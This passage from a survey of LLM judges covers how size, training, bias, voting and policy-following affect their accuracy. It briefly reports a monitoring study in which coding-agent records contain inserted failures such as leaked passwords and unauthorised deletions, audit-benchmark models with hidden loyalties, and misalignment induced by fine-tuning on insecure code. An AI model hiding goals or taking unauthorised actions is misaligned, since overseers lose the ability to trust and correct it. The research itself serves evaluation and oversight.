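On LLMBar, most of the gain from size came by 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 46.3%, no better than guessing, to 61.7% at that size, and a judge eight times larger added only 6 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two improvements between neighbouring sizes were significant, both from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one on LLMBar and the other on Chatbot Arena. GLM-5.1 beat the largest Qwen3 judge by 22 points on LLMBar, so a more capable model clearly helps on misleading pairs. It is unclear how much of that lead came from size, because the two models also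 differ in their training.

The larger Qwen3 judges did no better than the smaller ones on PandaLM. Disagreement between the human annotators doesn't explain this, because the best judge's kappa was 0.753, well below the 0.920 the annotators reached with one another. A developer who tested the judges only on PandaLM would see no reason to use the 32-billion-parameter version, but would rule out the 1.7-billion-parameter one after testing on LLMBar.

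MT-Bench leaves less room for a better judge to score higher. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 general judges, from Qwen3 8B to models released in early 2026, against the benchmark's expert preferences. Excluding ties, the judges' agreement with the experts ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%. The experts in Zheng and colleagues' original study agreed with one another 81% of the time on a similar measure, so even a perfect judge couldn't do much better than these.

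The same judges score lower on kappa, between 0.376 and 0.511. The paper attributes the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa near 0.48 to chance, assuming that chance alone would produce agreement on a third of items. But on that assumption, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.775, so chance isn't the main reason for the gap. Much of it probably arises because the agreement figure excludes ties and kappa includes them. Even so, general judges often disagree with experts.

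### Telling right from wrong without a reference

Size and capability should matter more when the judge must work out for itself which answer is correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the premise that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both, so style offers few clues to which is correct. The pairs test knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and programming (42).

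GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing as a judge of these pairs. The test is probably harder for GPT-4o than for comparable models, since the questions are ones it found difficult, but other weak judges did no better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen3 8B picked the correct answer 64.5% of the time (kappa 0.289) and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 95.6% of the time (kappa 0.875). On MT-Bench preferences, their kappas were 0.406 and 0.489, so a developer who compared them only on preferences would miss most of the difference.

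Size explains little of this gap. Llama 3.3 70B is almost nine times as large as Qwen3 8B, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was slightly lower, at 0.283. It came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, ahead of only Mixtral 8x22B, an even larger model from early 2024. GPT-oss 120B, an open model from 2025, reached a kappa of 0.687. It was also cheaper than Qwen3 8B through an API, at $0.15 per million input tokens compared with $0.20. Small judges are therefore not always the cheapest, at least for users who don't run them on their own machines.

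Reasoning before the verdict can partly substitute for extra parameters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list JudgeBench scores for OpenAI's o3-mini that average 74.8% over the four categories at low reasoning effort and 86.2% at high effort. *Reliability without Validity* suppressed built-in reasoning in seven of its judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even, so those judges may do better in ordinary use.

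Reasoning before grading doesn't always make a judge more accurate when it has the reference answer. In *SLMJury*, reasoning first raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 96% to 86% on a set of mathematics problems. According to Laddha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B tended to follow the student's plausible steps to the wrong conclusion, when it only needed to compare the final answer with the reference.

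### How far training can take a small judge

Small specialised judges can beat much larger general ones on average, though the best evidence for this is disputed. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. Earlier reward models handled the rest, along with large general models whose prompts included similar human-labelled examples.

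RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, mostly gives the judge four answers, only one of them correct, so guessing scores 25%. Its "precise instructions" category has requests such as answering without the letter u. "Focus" tests whether the judge can recognise answers that stay on topic. "Ties" has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge should score every correct answer above any wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The table includes two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1.

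| Judge | Average | Mathematics | Factuality | Ties | Precise instructions | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, 8 billion | 72.8 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Malik and colleagues, 70 billion | 76.1 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 41.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 71.6 | 58.2 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Llama) | 84.1 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
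| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The first two rows are the closest to a test of size alone. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 7 to 12 points higher on mathematics, factuality and ties, and slightly lower on the other three. This fits the idea that size helps when the judge needs knowledge or calculation, and that a smaller model can already recognise an unsafe or off-topic answer.

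The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points on average but trailed it by 12 points on mathematics. Its starting model mattered as well as its size. With the same training data, the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1, while the one built on Qwen3 scored 78.2. Doubling the Qwen3 version from 4 to 8 billion parameters added less than 3 points.

On JudgeBench, the Llama-based Skywork model averaged 80.0% over the four categories, above GPT-4o (59.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.8%) but below o3-mini at high effort (86.2%). The benchmark's scoring rules favour reward models when judges are weak. A general judge compares each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict, so one that guessed independently each time would score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it and guessing would score 50%.

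An experimental Skywork model, trained on the 26 million pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 83.4%. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) thought these results were suspiciously good and looked for a sign that the model had adapted to the test. JudgeBench's knowledge questions tell the answering model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, so Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters.

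On the edited knowledge questions, the experimental model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 21 questions out of 154. The standard 8-billion model lost 7 questions, falling from 74.7% to 70.1%, and three other Skywork models lost 8 or 9. The experimental model had beaten the standard one on the original questions but did worse on the edited ones, apparently because its extra training had taught it something about the format. Liu and colleagues report removing overlaps with test data from their training data, but they hadn't released it when Zhilin Wang wrote, so nobody outside could check.

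The comparison with o3-mini also depends on how the scores are averaged. Liu and colleagues average the four category scores, which puts o3-mini ahead by 86.2% to 83.4%. JudgeBench's official method counts every question equally, and with it Zhilin Wang measured 82% for the experimental model and 80.9% for o3-mini. Knowledge questions make up 44% of the test, so the experimental model's lead depends on the category where its score is most doubtful.

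A high benchmark score also does not guarantee that a judge is useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used to train a chatbot. Wang had complained that the Skywork report contained no such training test, but *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, a later version of that report, includes strong downstream results.

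To check their benchmark, RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The quality of the models' choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models to train chatbots. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, and chatbots did worse when they were built from a different starting model than the reward model. The first result matters more here because choosing between finished answers is closer to what a judge does in evaluation.

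### Bias and severity

Weak judges tend to be more easily swayed by the order of the answers and by padding. In the study by Yang and colleagues, swapping the two answers reversed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B's bias rate for padded answers was 0.547, about four times the MiniMax figure. Across eight judges, accuracy and reversal rate had a correlation of −0.957. The two measures are partly linked, because a judge that can't tell which answer is better has little to go on except position.

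Large judges can still have a strong position bias. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50% when every pair was shown in both orders. Qwen3 8B was the worst, at 19.2 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4. But GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini by 1.3. Most judges were also less consistent on harder questions. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

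Testing whether a judge repeats its verdicts doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges measured, at 0.992, because it favoured the same position each time.

Instructions can also shift a weak judge's standards. When Laddha and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking the judge to be lenient, Llama-3.1-8B began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

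Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) covers newer large models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Apollo, a safety research organisation, inserted failures, such as a leaked password or an unauthorised deletion, into records of AI coding sessions. Sixteen general judges then rated 2,904 of these records for severity from 1 to 10. The reference ratings came from several language models that were told which failure had been inserted, so the test measures agreement with other models. However, the researchers agreed with the reference ratings in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed.

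Larger and newer judges ranked the failures better and varied less when they rated the same record again. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Without reasoning, it reached 0.89, while two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 0.69 and 0.72. Reasoning raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09, which closed less than half of their gap with Opus.

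Even the best judges differed in severity. In one session, an agent saved a website token to a file after correctly noting that such tokens are public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the reference rating of 2, while GPT-5.5 gave 7 and the tiny GPT-5.4 Nano gave 8. If ratings of 7 or more triggered human review, the choice between the two strong judges would determine whether a person reviewed this case.

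### Several votes from small judges

A group of small judges might replace a large one at lower cost, but only if its members make different mistakes, so that the majority can be right when one member is wrong. Yang and colleagues had a single judge vote several times on each question, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and measured how strongly its errors were correlated.

Their model gives each question its own probability *q* that the judge will get it right. If *p* is the judge's average accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between its errors, *q* follows a beta distribution:

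$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

When *ρ* is near 0, *q* is about the same for every question and the votes are independent. When *ρ* is near 1, *q* is close to 0 or 1, so the judge's votes on a question are nearly always all right or all wrong. The expected accuracy of a majority of three votes is the average of $3q^2 - 2q^3$ across questions. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, three independent votes would give 78.4%. They give 70.4% when *ρ* is 0.7 and 70.0% when it is 0.95.

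The measured correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The formula's predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points in every case, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 or 9.

Combining models adds little accuracy when the verdict is simply right or wrong. The best of ten three-judge panels in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. Letting the judges debate lowered accuracy, because a judge with the correct verdict sometimes changed it to match two that were wrong.

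Mixing different judge models helps more with numerical ratings, since one judge's harshness can offset another's leniency. Apollo Research found that averaging the ratings of two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive model, and that adding a second model almost always helped more than running the same one again. It chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them, so their advantage would probably be smaller on new cases.

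### Which tasks need a judge that can solve the problem

A judge with a trustworthy reference answer only needs to find the student's final answer and recognise whether it means the same thing, and models with about 4 billion parameters do this well. Spotting an off-topic answer doesn't require solving the problem either, and the larger of Malik and colleagues' two Llama models was no better at it than the smaller. LLMBar is a partial exception, because small judges did badly at choosing which of two answers followed the instruction when the wrong one was made to look attractive.

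Judges most clearly need problem-solving ability when they check code or mathematics without a reference answer. On JudgeBench's 42 programming pairs, o3-mini at high effort made no errors, while the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork model made 9. On RewardBench 2's mathematics questions, which came from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every reward model in the table by at least 12 points.

JudgeBench's mathematics pairs seem to contradict this, since the same Skywork model scored 89.3% and o3-mini 87.5%, but there are only 56 pairs, so the two models differ by one pair. A reward model could also pick the correct answer by spotting a flaw in the wrong one, or by relying on surface features that happen to go with correct answers. The scores are consistent with either explanation, and only spotting flaws would carry over to new problems.

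A judge that can solve a problem may still misgrade answers to it, as GPT-4 did with the book prices, if it copies the reasoning in front of it instead of doing its own. One of the prompts that Tan and colleagues tested guards against this by having the judge write its own answer before it compares the other two. That helps only if the judge's own answer is right, so a small judge gains more from a reference answer that someone has already checked.

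## What a specialised judge can and cannot grade

Users often want a specialised judge to grade material unlike what it was trained on. A company might train a judge to compare chatbot answers and later need it to score single answers for factual accuracy, or to apply a recently rewritten safety policy. The first specialised judges performed badly when the task changed like this. Some newer ones perform much better, mainly because their developers trained them on varied criteria.

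### Four early judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues tested four judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of answers, Prometheus to score single answers, and Auto-J to do both. The table's first three columns show the share of pairwise verdicts that matched the labels, and the last shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores. The DeBERTa row comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained a small classifier on each judge's data.

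| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa, trained on each set | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

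On their own tests, the three pairwise judges came within 7 percentage points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it. But GPT-4 had labelled both the training data and the test set for Prometheus, so Prometheus's result measures how closely it reproduces a particular set of GPT-4 grades.

The judges' accuracy fell most when the grading format changed. Prometheus matched only 24.6% of the labels on JudgeLM's pairs when it had to choose between two answers directly, but 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. Judges that had already learned to compare pairs lost less accuracy on one another's tests, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own. All four judges had trained on single exchanges, and they also did poorly on the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, scoring between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

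The worst results came from the four adversarial sets in LLMBar, where the wrong answer looks better. The fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, and GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the fine-tuned judges chose the better-looking wrong answer more often than the right one. This had not shown up on their own test sets, presumably because the better answer there usually looked better too.

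Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to grade specific aspects of an answer. On HaluEval, which tests whether a judge can spot invented facts in answers, summaries and dialogues, Auto-J was right 53% to 63% of the time and GPT-4 72% to 84.5%. Prometheus, a judge built to apply detailed criteria, was right 44.5% to 51% of the time. These figures may overstate the accuracy of the two fine-tuned judges, because the researchers searched for the cut-off score that gave each the best result.

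### Evidence that the judges had become classifiers

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judge models into task-specific classifiers that sorted answers by patterns in their training data and had largely lost the ability to follow instructions.

Their DeBERTa experiment tested part of this idea. DeBERTa is about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge and doesn't generate text. It nearly matched the released judges on the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests. On PandaLM's test, it had higher accuracy than PandaLM but a lower F1 (51.8 compared with 61.0). It did far worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many examples exceeded its 512-token limit.

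The researchers then compared DeBERTa with two versions of Vicuna-7B trained on the same data, one that wrote its verdict and one that returned only a label or score. On the Prometheus test, the three models' scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or above, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. So the home tests didn't require the wider abilities of a language model. Still, any models fitted to the same labels would probably agree, and the comparison can't show whether the larger judges had lost those abilities or just had no use for them.

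When asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their original output format. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. Telling Auto-J to look for invented facts lowered its accuracy on HaluEval by less than 2 percentage points.

On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, a prompt adapted to safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it still responded to some instructions. GPT-4 didn't always benefit from a richer prompt. Worked examples lowered its accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, although Huang and colleagues write that such prompting improved the closed models by a large margin. The fine-tuned judges were less flexible than GPT-4, but the term "classifier" is too strong, at least for Auto-J. Huang and colleagues still saw a use for such judges, with GPT-4 grading the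 cases where the judges' confidence was low.

Later judges have overturned several of these findings. Prometheus 2 grades both single answers and pairs. The Skywork reward model's results on RewardBench 2 suggest that factuality is no longer a general weakness of small specialised judges. But a standard reward model doesn't take a rubric as input, so these results don't show that a specialised judge can apply criteria it wasn't trained on.

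### Custom criteria in 2026

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) gave custom criteria to Prometheus 2 and three families of guard models (Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma). Guard models are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs for unsafe content. Six of the eight datasets contained undesired content, such as illegal advice, personal information or text that could harm a company's brand. The other two covered truthfulness and similarity of meaning, and Prometheus 2 was the only one of these models that could be used on them. For comparison, the researchers gave a plain prompt to Qwen2.5 7B, a general model about the same size as most of the specialised ones.

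All the specialised judges had a lower average F1 than Qwen2.5 7B. ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing, even in the version with 27 billion parameters, so extra size didn't make up for its mismatch with the custom criteria. Llama Guard 3 applied some of these criteria but struggled with brand harm, which isn't a standard safety category. Prometheus 2 beat Qwen2.5 7B only on personal information.

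The specialised judge Granite Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories of undesired content, but its average was lower because its losses in the other two outweighed those gains. A developer who needed only those four categories would have had good reason to choose it.

The study used only 534 examples, of which just 34 were jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), and one person labelled them all. The researchers also asked for yes-or-no verdicts, which Prometheus 2 had not learned to give. They had already found that the model gave unexpected results with custom prompts, so they used its developers' template. The model's poor results may therefore reflect the output format as much as the criteria, in which case the format problem of 2023 had shrunk but not disappeared.

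### Whether safety judges follow a changed policy

A safety judge's rubric is a policy that defines what counts as unsafe, and policies differ between organisations. For example, a newspaper's writing assistant has to discuss violence, while a children's app may need to avoid it. Newer guard models accept a written policy in the prompt, so a company can change the rules without retraining the judge.

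Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether a judge follows its policy, because a judge can ignore a policy that matches common ideas about harm and still be right. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) therefore uses policies written to depart from those ideas. One declares every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another makes any mention of a sensitive category unsafe, so that even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" counts as a violation.

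The researchers tested 13 judges, three of them specialised for safety, on 779 requests in four languages. The new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average. Removing the standard policy from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been relying on their training.

An absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, helped to distinguish judges that misunderstood a policy from judges that kept applying the definition of "unsafe" they had been trained on. Most of the judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless topics. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard did much worse on this trivial task. Alloula and colleagues think safety training had fixed these two judges' definition of "unsafe" too firmly. The third specialised judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which OpenAI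 had trained to apply written policies, was not among the poor performers.

General judges can be rigid too. When the researchers applied the ball-sports policy to genuinely harmful requests, the correct judgement was always "safe", but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya, like Nemotron, misjudged at least 15% of the requests. In the tests with more realistic policies, GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

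Much of the rigidity seems to come from the word "unsafe" itself. When the researchers kept the same rules but asked judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. This didn't always make them more accurate. Under the policy on self-harm and sexual content, balanced accuracy on requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, but under the stricter policy it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges graded answers along with the requests. (Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight.)

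*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found general judges far more responsive. Weng and colleagues gave five of them records of AI agents at work, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes were in the correct direction, from unsafe to safe. The two studies are compatible. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases, where a small shift in the threshold can decide the verdict, and their policies stayed closer to ordinary ideas of safety. Their study also doesn't establish how many verdicts should have changed.

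The general judges in that study also reacted to changes that should not have mattered. Moving a policy's exceptions to a section at the front, without altering their content, changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than repeating the original prompt did. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge tested, changed no more verdicts after such rewording than when the prompt was repeated. More capable judges therefore seem less sensitive to these changes, though one large model is weak evidence.

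### Finding the rule that was broken

A more precise test takes an example that breaks a known rule and deletes only that rule from the policy. A judge that follows the policy should now call the example safe. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran this test on DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply written policies, and on the general model Qwen3-4B. DynaGuard changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases, and Qwen3-4B in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

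The 64% needs some caution, because a judge that tends to answer "safe" will score well on this test. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9, so it was probably missing many violations. The reasoning version is a fairer comparison because its F1 was 55.1, close to DynaGuard's 56.6. It still responded to the rule's deletion more than twice as often as DynaGuard did.

DynaGuard's accuracy also depended on the order of the rules. With the rules in their original order, it was the most accurate judge in the comparison, at 81.7%. When the researchers shuffled them, its accuracy fell to 74.2%, below the 77.7% of Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

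Real policies include exceptions and conditions, which make the rules depend on one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. The third has a similar structure but uses the terms of an invented framework, so that a judge can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. A judge succeeds only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, about six on average.

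| Judge | What it received | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

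GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is large as well as specialised, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to explain why its performance fell so sharply on whole policies with exceptions. Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with the exceptions and conditions that affected that rule. It could apply a single rule but not work out how 29 rules interacted. The experiment doesn't show whether specialisation caused this, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the general model from which OpenAI made it. The labels came from majority votes among large general models, with human experts checking a sample, which may favour judges like GPT-5.5.

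Grading one rule at a time also takes more work. With 29 rules, the judge has to run 29 times on each conversation, and somebody must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

### Training judges on changing policies

If a judge becomes rigid because it always trains on the same rules, varying the rules should help. Li, Zhao and Xiao trained their guard, LPG-4B, on the principle that no two examples should have the same list of rules. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their policy benchmarks, the highest of any guard they tested that accepts written policies.

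Two guard models from the autumn of 2026, both called AdaGuard, provide similar evidence. The first *AdaGuard* (2026), from September, has 8 billion parameters and takes policies written by its users. It beat all the other models compared, including those available only through an API, on a test of 1,000 examples built by its own developers. The second *AdaGuard* (2026), from October, has 4 billion parameters. On policies supplied at the time of grading, it had an F1 of 88.2, ahead of every other guard model tested and just behind the 88.8 of Gemma 4 26B, a much larger general model.

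The finding that fine-tuned judges ignore changes to their instructions still holds for some specialised judges, but no longer for the best ones. DynaGuard was also trained to read policies, yet it failed the deletion test more often than a general model half its size. A guard model labelled "policy-following" therefore may not follow policies. Neither AdaGuard result shows how the models would handle the complicated exceptions in *SafePyramid*.

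### A small scorer outside its training domain

The evidence so far suggests that a judge trained on narrow data will fail outside it, but one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter scorer gave a different result. The experiment built on the finding that a model fine-tuned on insecure code may also start to behave badly on unrelated topics.

The experimenter fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one on 5,000 examples of secure code and one on 5,000 examples of insecure code. Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, then learned to score code from the same collection, with a target of 0 for secure examples and 100 for insecure ones. Finally, both copies of Gemma 3 12B answered everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat that looks fresh is safe to eat during pregnancy.

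The scorer was trained only on code, yet it gave the copy trained on insecure code higher scores on these questions. The average difference was small but statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to judge the same answers, couldn't tell the two copies apart, and neither could Gemma 2 2B before its training. The bad answers were rarely blatant and tended to differ in how they framed a risk, often late in the text.

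What the scorer detected is less clear. The code that trained it and the code that trained the two copies came from the same source, so it may have picked up traces of that source's style. An earlier version flagged any sign of fine-tuning, good or bad, so the experimenter added a copy with harmless training as a control. The scorer also missed flaws within its own field. Its training data had no examples of a dangerous kind of command that runs text as code, and the scorer passed a program with that flaw, which Sonnet caught.

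A follow-up experiment used the scorer in longer investigations on AuditBench, a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic. AuditBench contains versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden habits, such as a secret loyalty, for an AI auditor to uncover. Training on code alone didn't carry over to this setting, so the experimenter trained the scorer further on 413 conversations that Sonnet had graded. The auditor, also a Sonnet model, could then consult the scorer while questioning the target.

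A small first trial gave mixed results. In a second trial, the prompt told the auditor to consult the scorer early, and the success rate rose from 48% to 60%, but the overall gain disappeared in a larger third trial. The scorer significantly helped with only one habit, which it had been trained on and which the auditor had struggled to find alone. The scorer had also been trained on the secret loyalty, but there it made the auditor significantly worse by drawing it away from a correct line of inquiry. It had no clear effect on two habits it had not been trained on. The scorer also did not save money, because the auditor accounted for at least 97% of the cost and needed at least as many steps as before.

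One person ran both experiments, and they cover few models. The results make it plausible that a narrow judge can detect a signal that a strong general judge misses, but give little reason to expect it to do so reliably on new problems.

### When a narrow scope is an advantage

A specialised judge suits jobs where the criteria are stable and the material resembles its training data. Speed can be another reason to use one, because a guard that screens every message has to respond before the user notices a delay. LPG-4B ran about 11 times faster than a general model of the same size that reasoned at length.

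Narrow judges also suit qualities that labels capture better than a rubric can. Few people could write down how the subtly bad advice in the Gemma experiment differed from good advice, but anyone who knew which model had produced each answer could label it. When the criteria are easy to write down, a general judge needs no training data and is easier to change.

Rigidity can be useful. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately made safety judges resist new instructions. Such a judge is harder for a company to adapt to a new policy, but also harder for an attacker to sway by adding a line to the prompt asking for leniency. This protection may be incomplete. Nemotron, which kept applying its own definition of safety, was also the judge that changed its verdicts most often when the researchers added background information to the prompt, including information irrelevant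 to the request.

In all these cases, someone has to make sure the judge grades only what it was trained to grade, because it will return a confident-looking verdict on other material too. Its accuracy on the kind of material it was trained on does not reveal this problem, as the LLMBar results showed. A better check is to test it on a few dozen examples from the real job, including some wrong answers that look attractive. If the judge takes a written policy, the developer can also delete the rule that an example breaks and see whether the verdict changes.

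## What it means for a judge to be interpretable

A judge that returns confident verdicts on unfamiliar material would do less harm if its users could see why it gave them. People call a judge interpretable for three different reasons, and small size guarantees none of them. The case for small judges nevertheless assumes that users can see why a small open model gave a verdict but not why a large closed one did.

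Suppose a judge gives an essay about vaccines 3 out of 10. It might also give a written reason, such as that the essay misstates how long immunity lasts. It might give a separable score, with the 3 reported as the sum of 0.5 for accuracy, 1 for clarity and 1.5 for tone. Or a researcher might find a pattern of activity inside the network, remove it, and see the score rise to 7, which would be part of a causal account of the verdict.

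| | What the user gets | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | A few sentences | A judge that generates text | The reason may have played no part in the verdict |
| Separable score | Named scores and their weights | A judge built to add up its parts | A part may not measure what its name suggests |
| Causal account | The internal activity that the verdict depends on | Access to the weights | Researchers may misname the activity or test too few cases |

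### Why small size is not enough

Reading an 8-billion-parameter network at one weight per second would take about 250 years, and the reader would still have no idea what any of the weights did. Reading PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, would take about 13 years.

Interpretability depends more on access to a model than on its size, since researchers can study a very large open model with the same methods as a small one. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) presents a software library for examining reward models and notes that no tool of this kind works on models available only through an API.

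Smaller judges take less computation to study. With reward-lens, measuring how much each of 64 internal parts of an 8-billion-parameter judge affected a single comparison took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor. A larger judge would have more parts to measure, and each run would require more computation.

The judge's structure also affects how easily researchers can interpret it. A reward model gives them one number to explain, while an ordinary language model produces probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens. This advantage doesn't depend on the judge being small, since a reward model with 70 billion parameters has it too.

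### Whether written reasons reflect what drove the verdict

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the model that gave it. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, "Answer B is more detailed" may convince a reader even if the judge chose B because of its position. Researchers have no record of a judge's true reasons, so they usually change something irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes and whether the written explanation mentions the change.

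*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open general judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge read a document and two summaries, picked the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its choice. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. When two people checked 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

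The researchers then labelled summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older program that extracts sentences. Gemma-2-9B, which had chosen summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 comparisons without labels, now chose it in all 1,000. The other four judges each chose it in 290 to 490 more comparisons than before. The summaries hadn't changed, so an explanation that mentioned only their content couldn't fully account for these verdicts.

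It is less clear how the labels had this effect. If the judges simply preferred text labelled as a language model's, swapping the labels should have moved them towards summary 2. But Gemma still chose summary 1 in 800 comparisons, and Mistral-7B in all 1,000. Tapwal and colleagues describe the judges as anchored to the labels, but the counts suggest that adding labels pushed the judges towards summary 1 regardless of which summary had which label.

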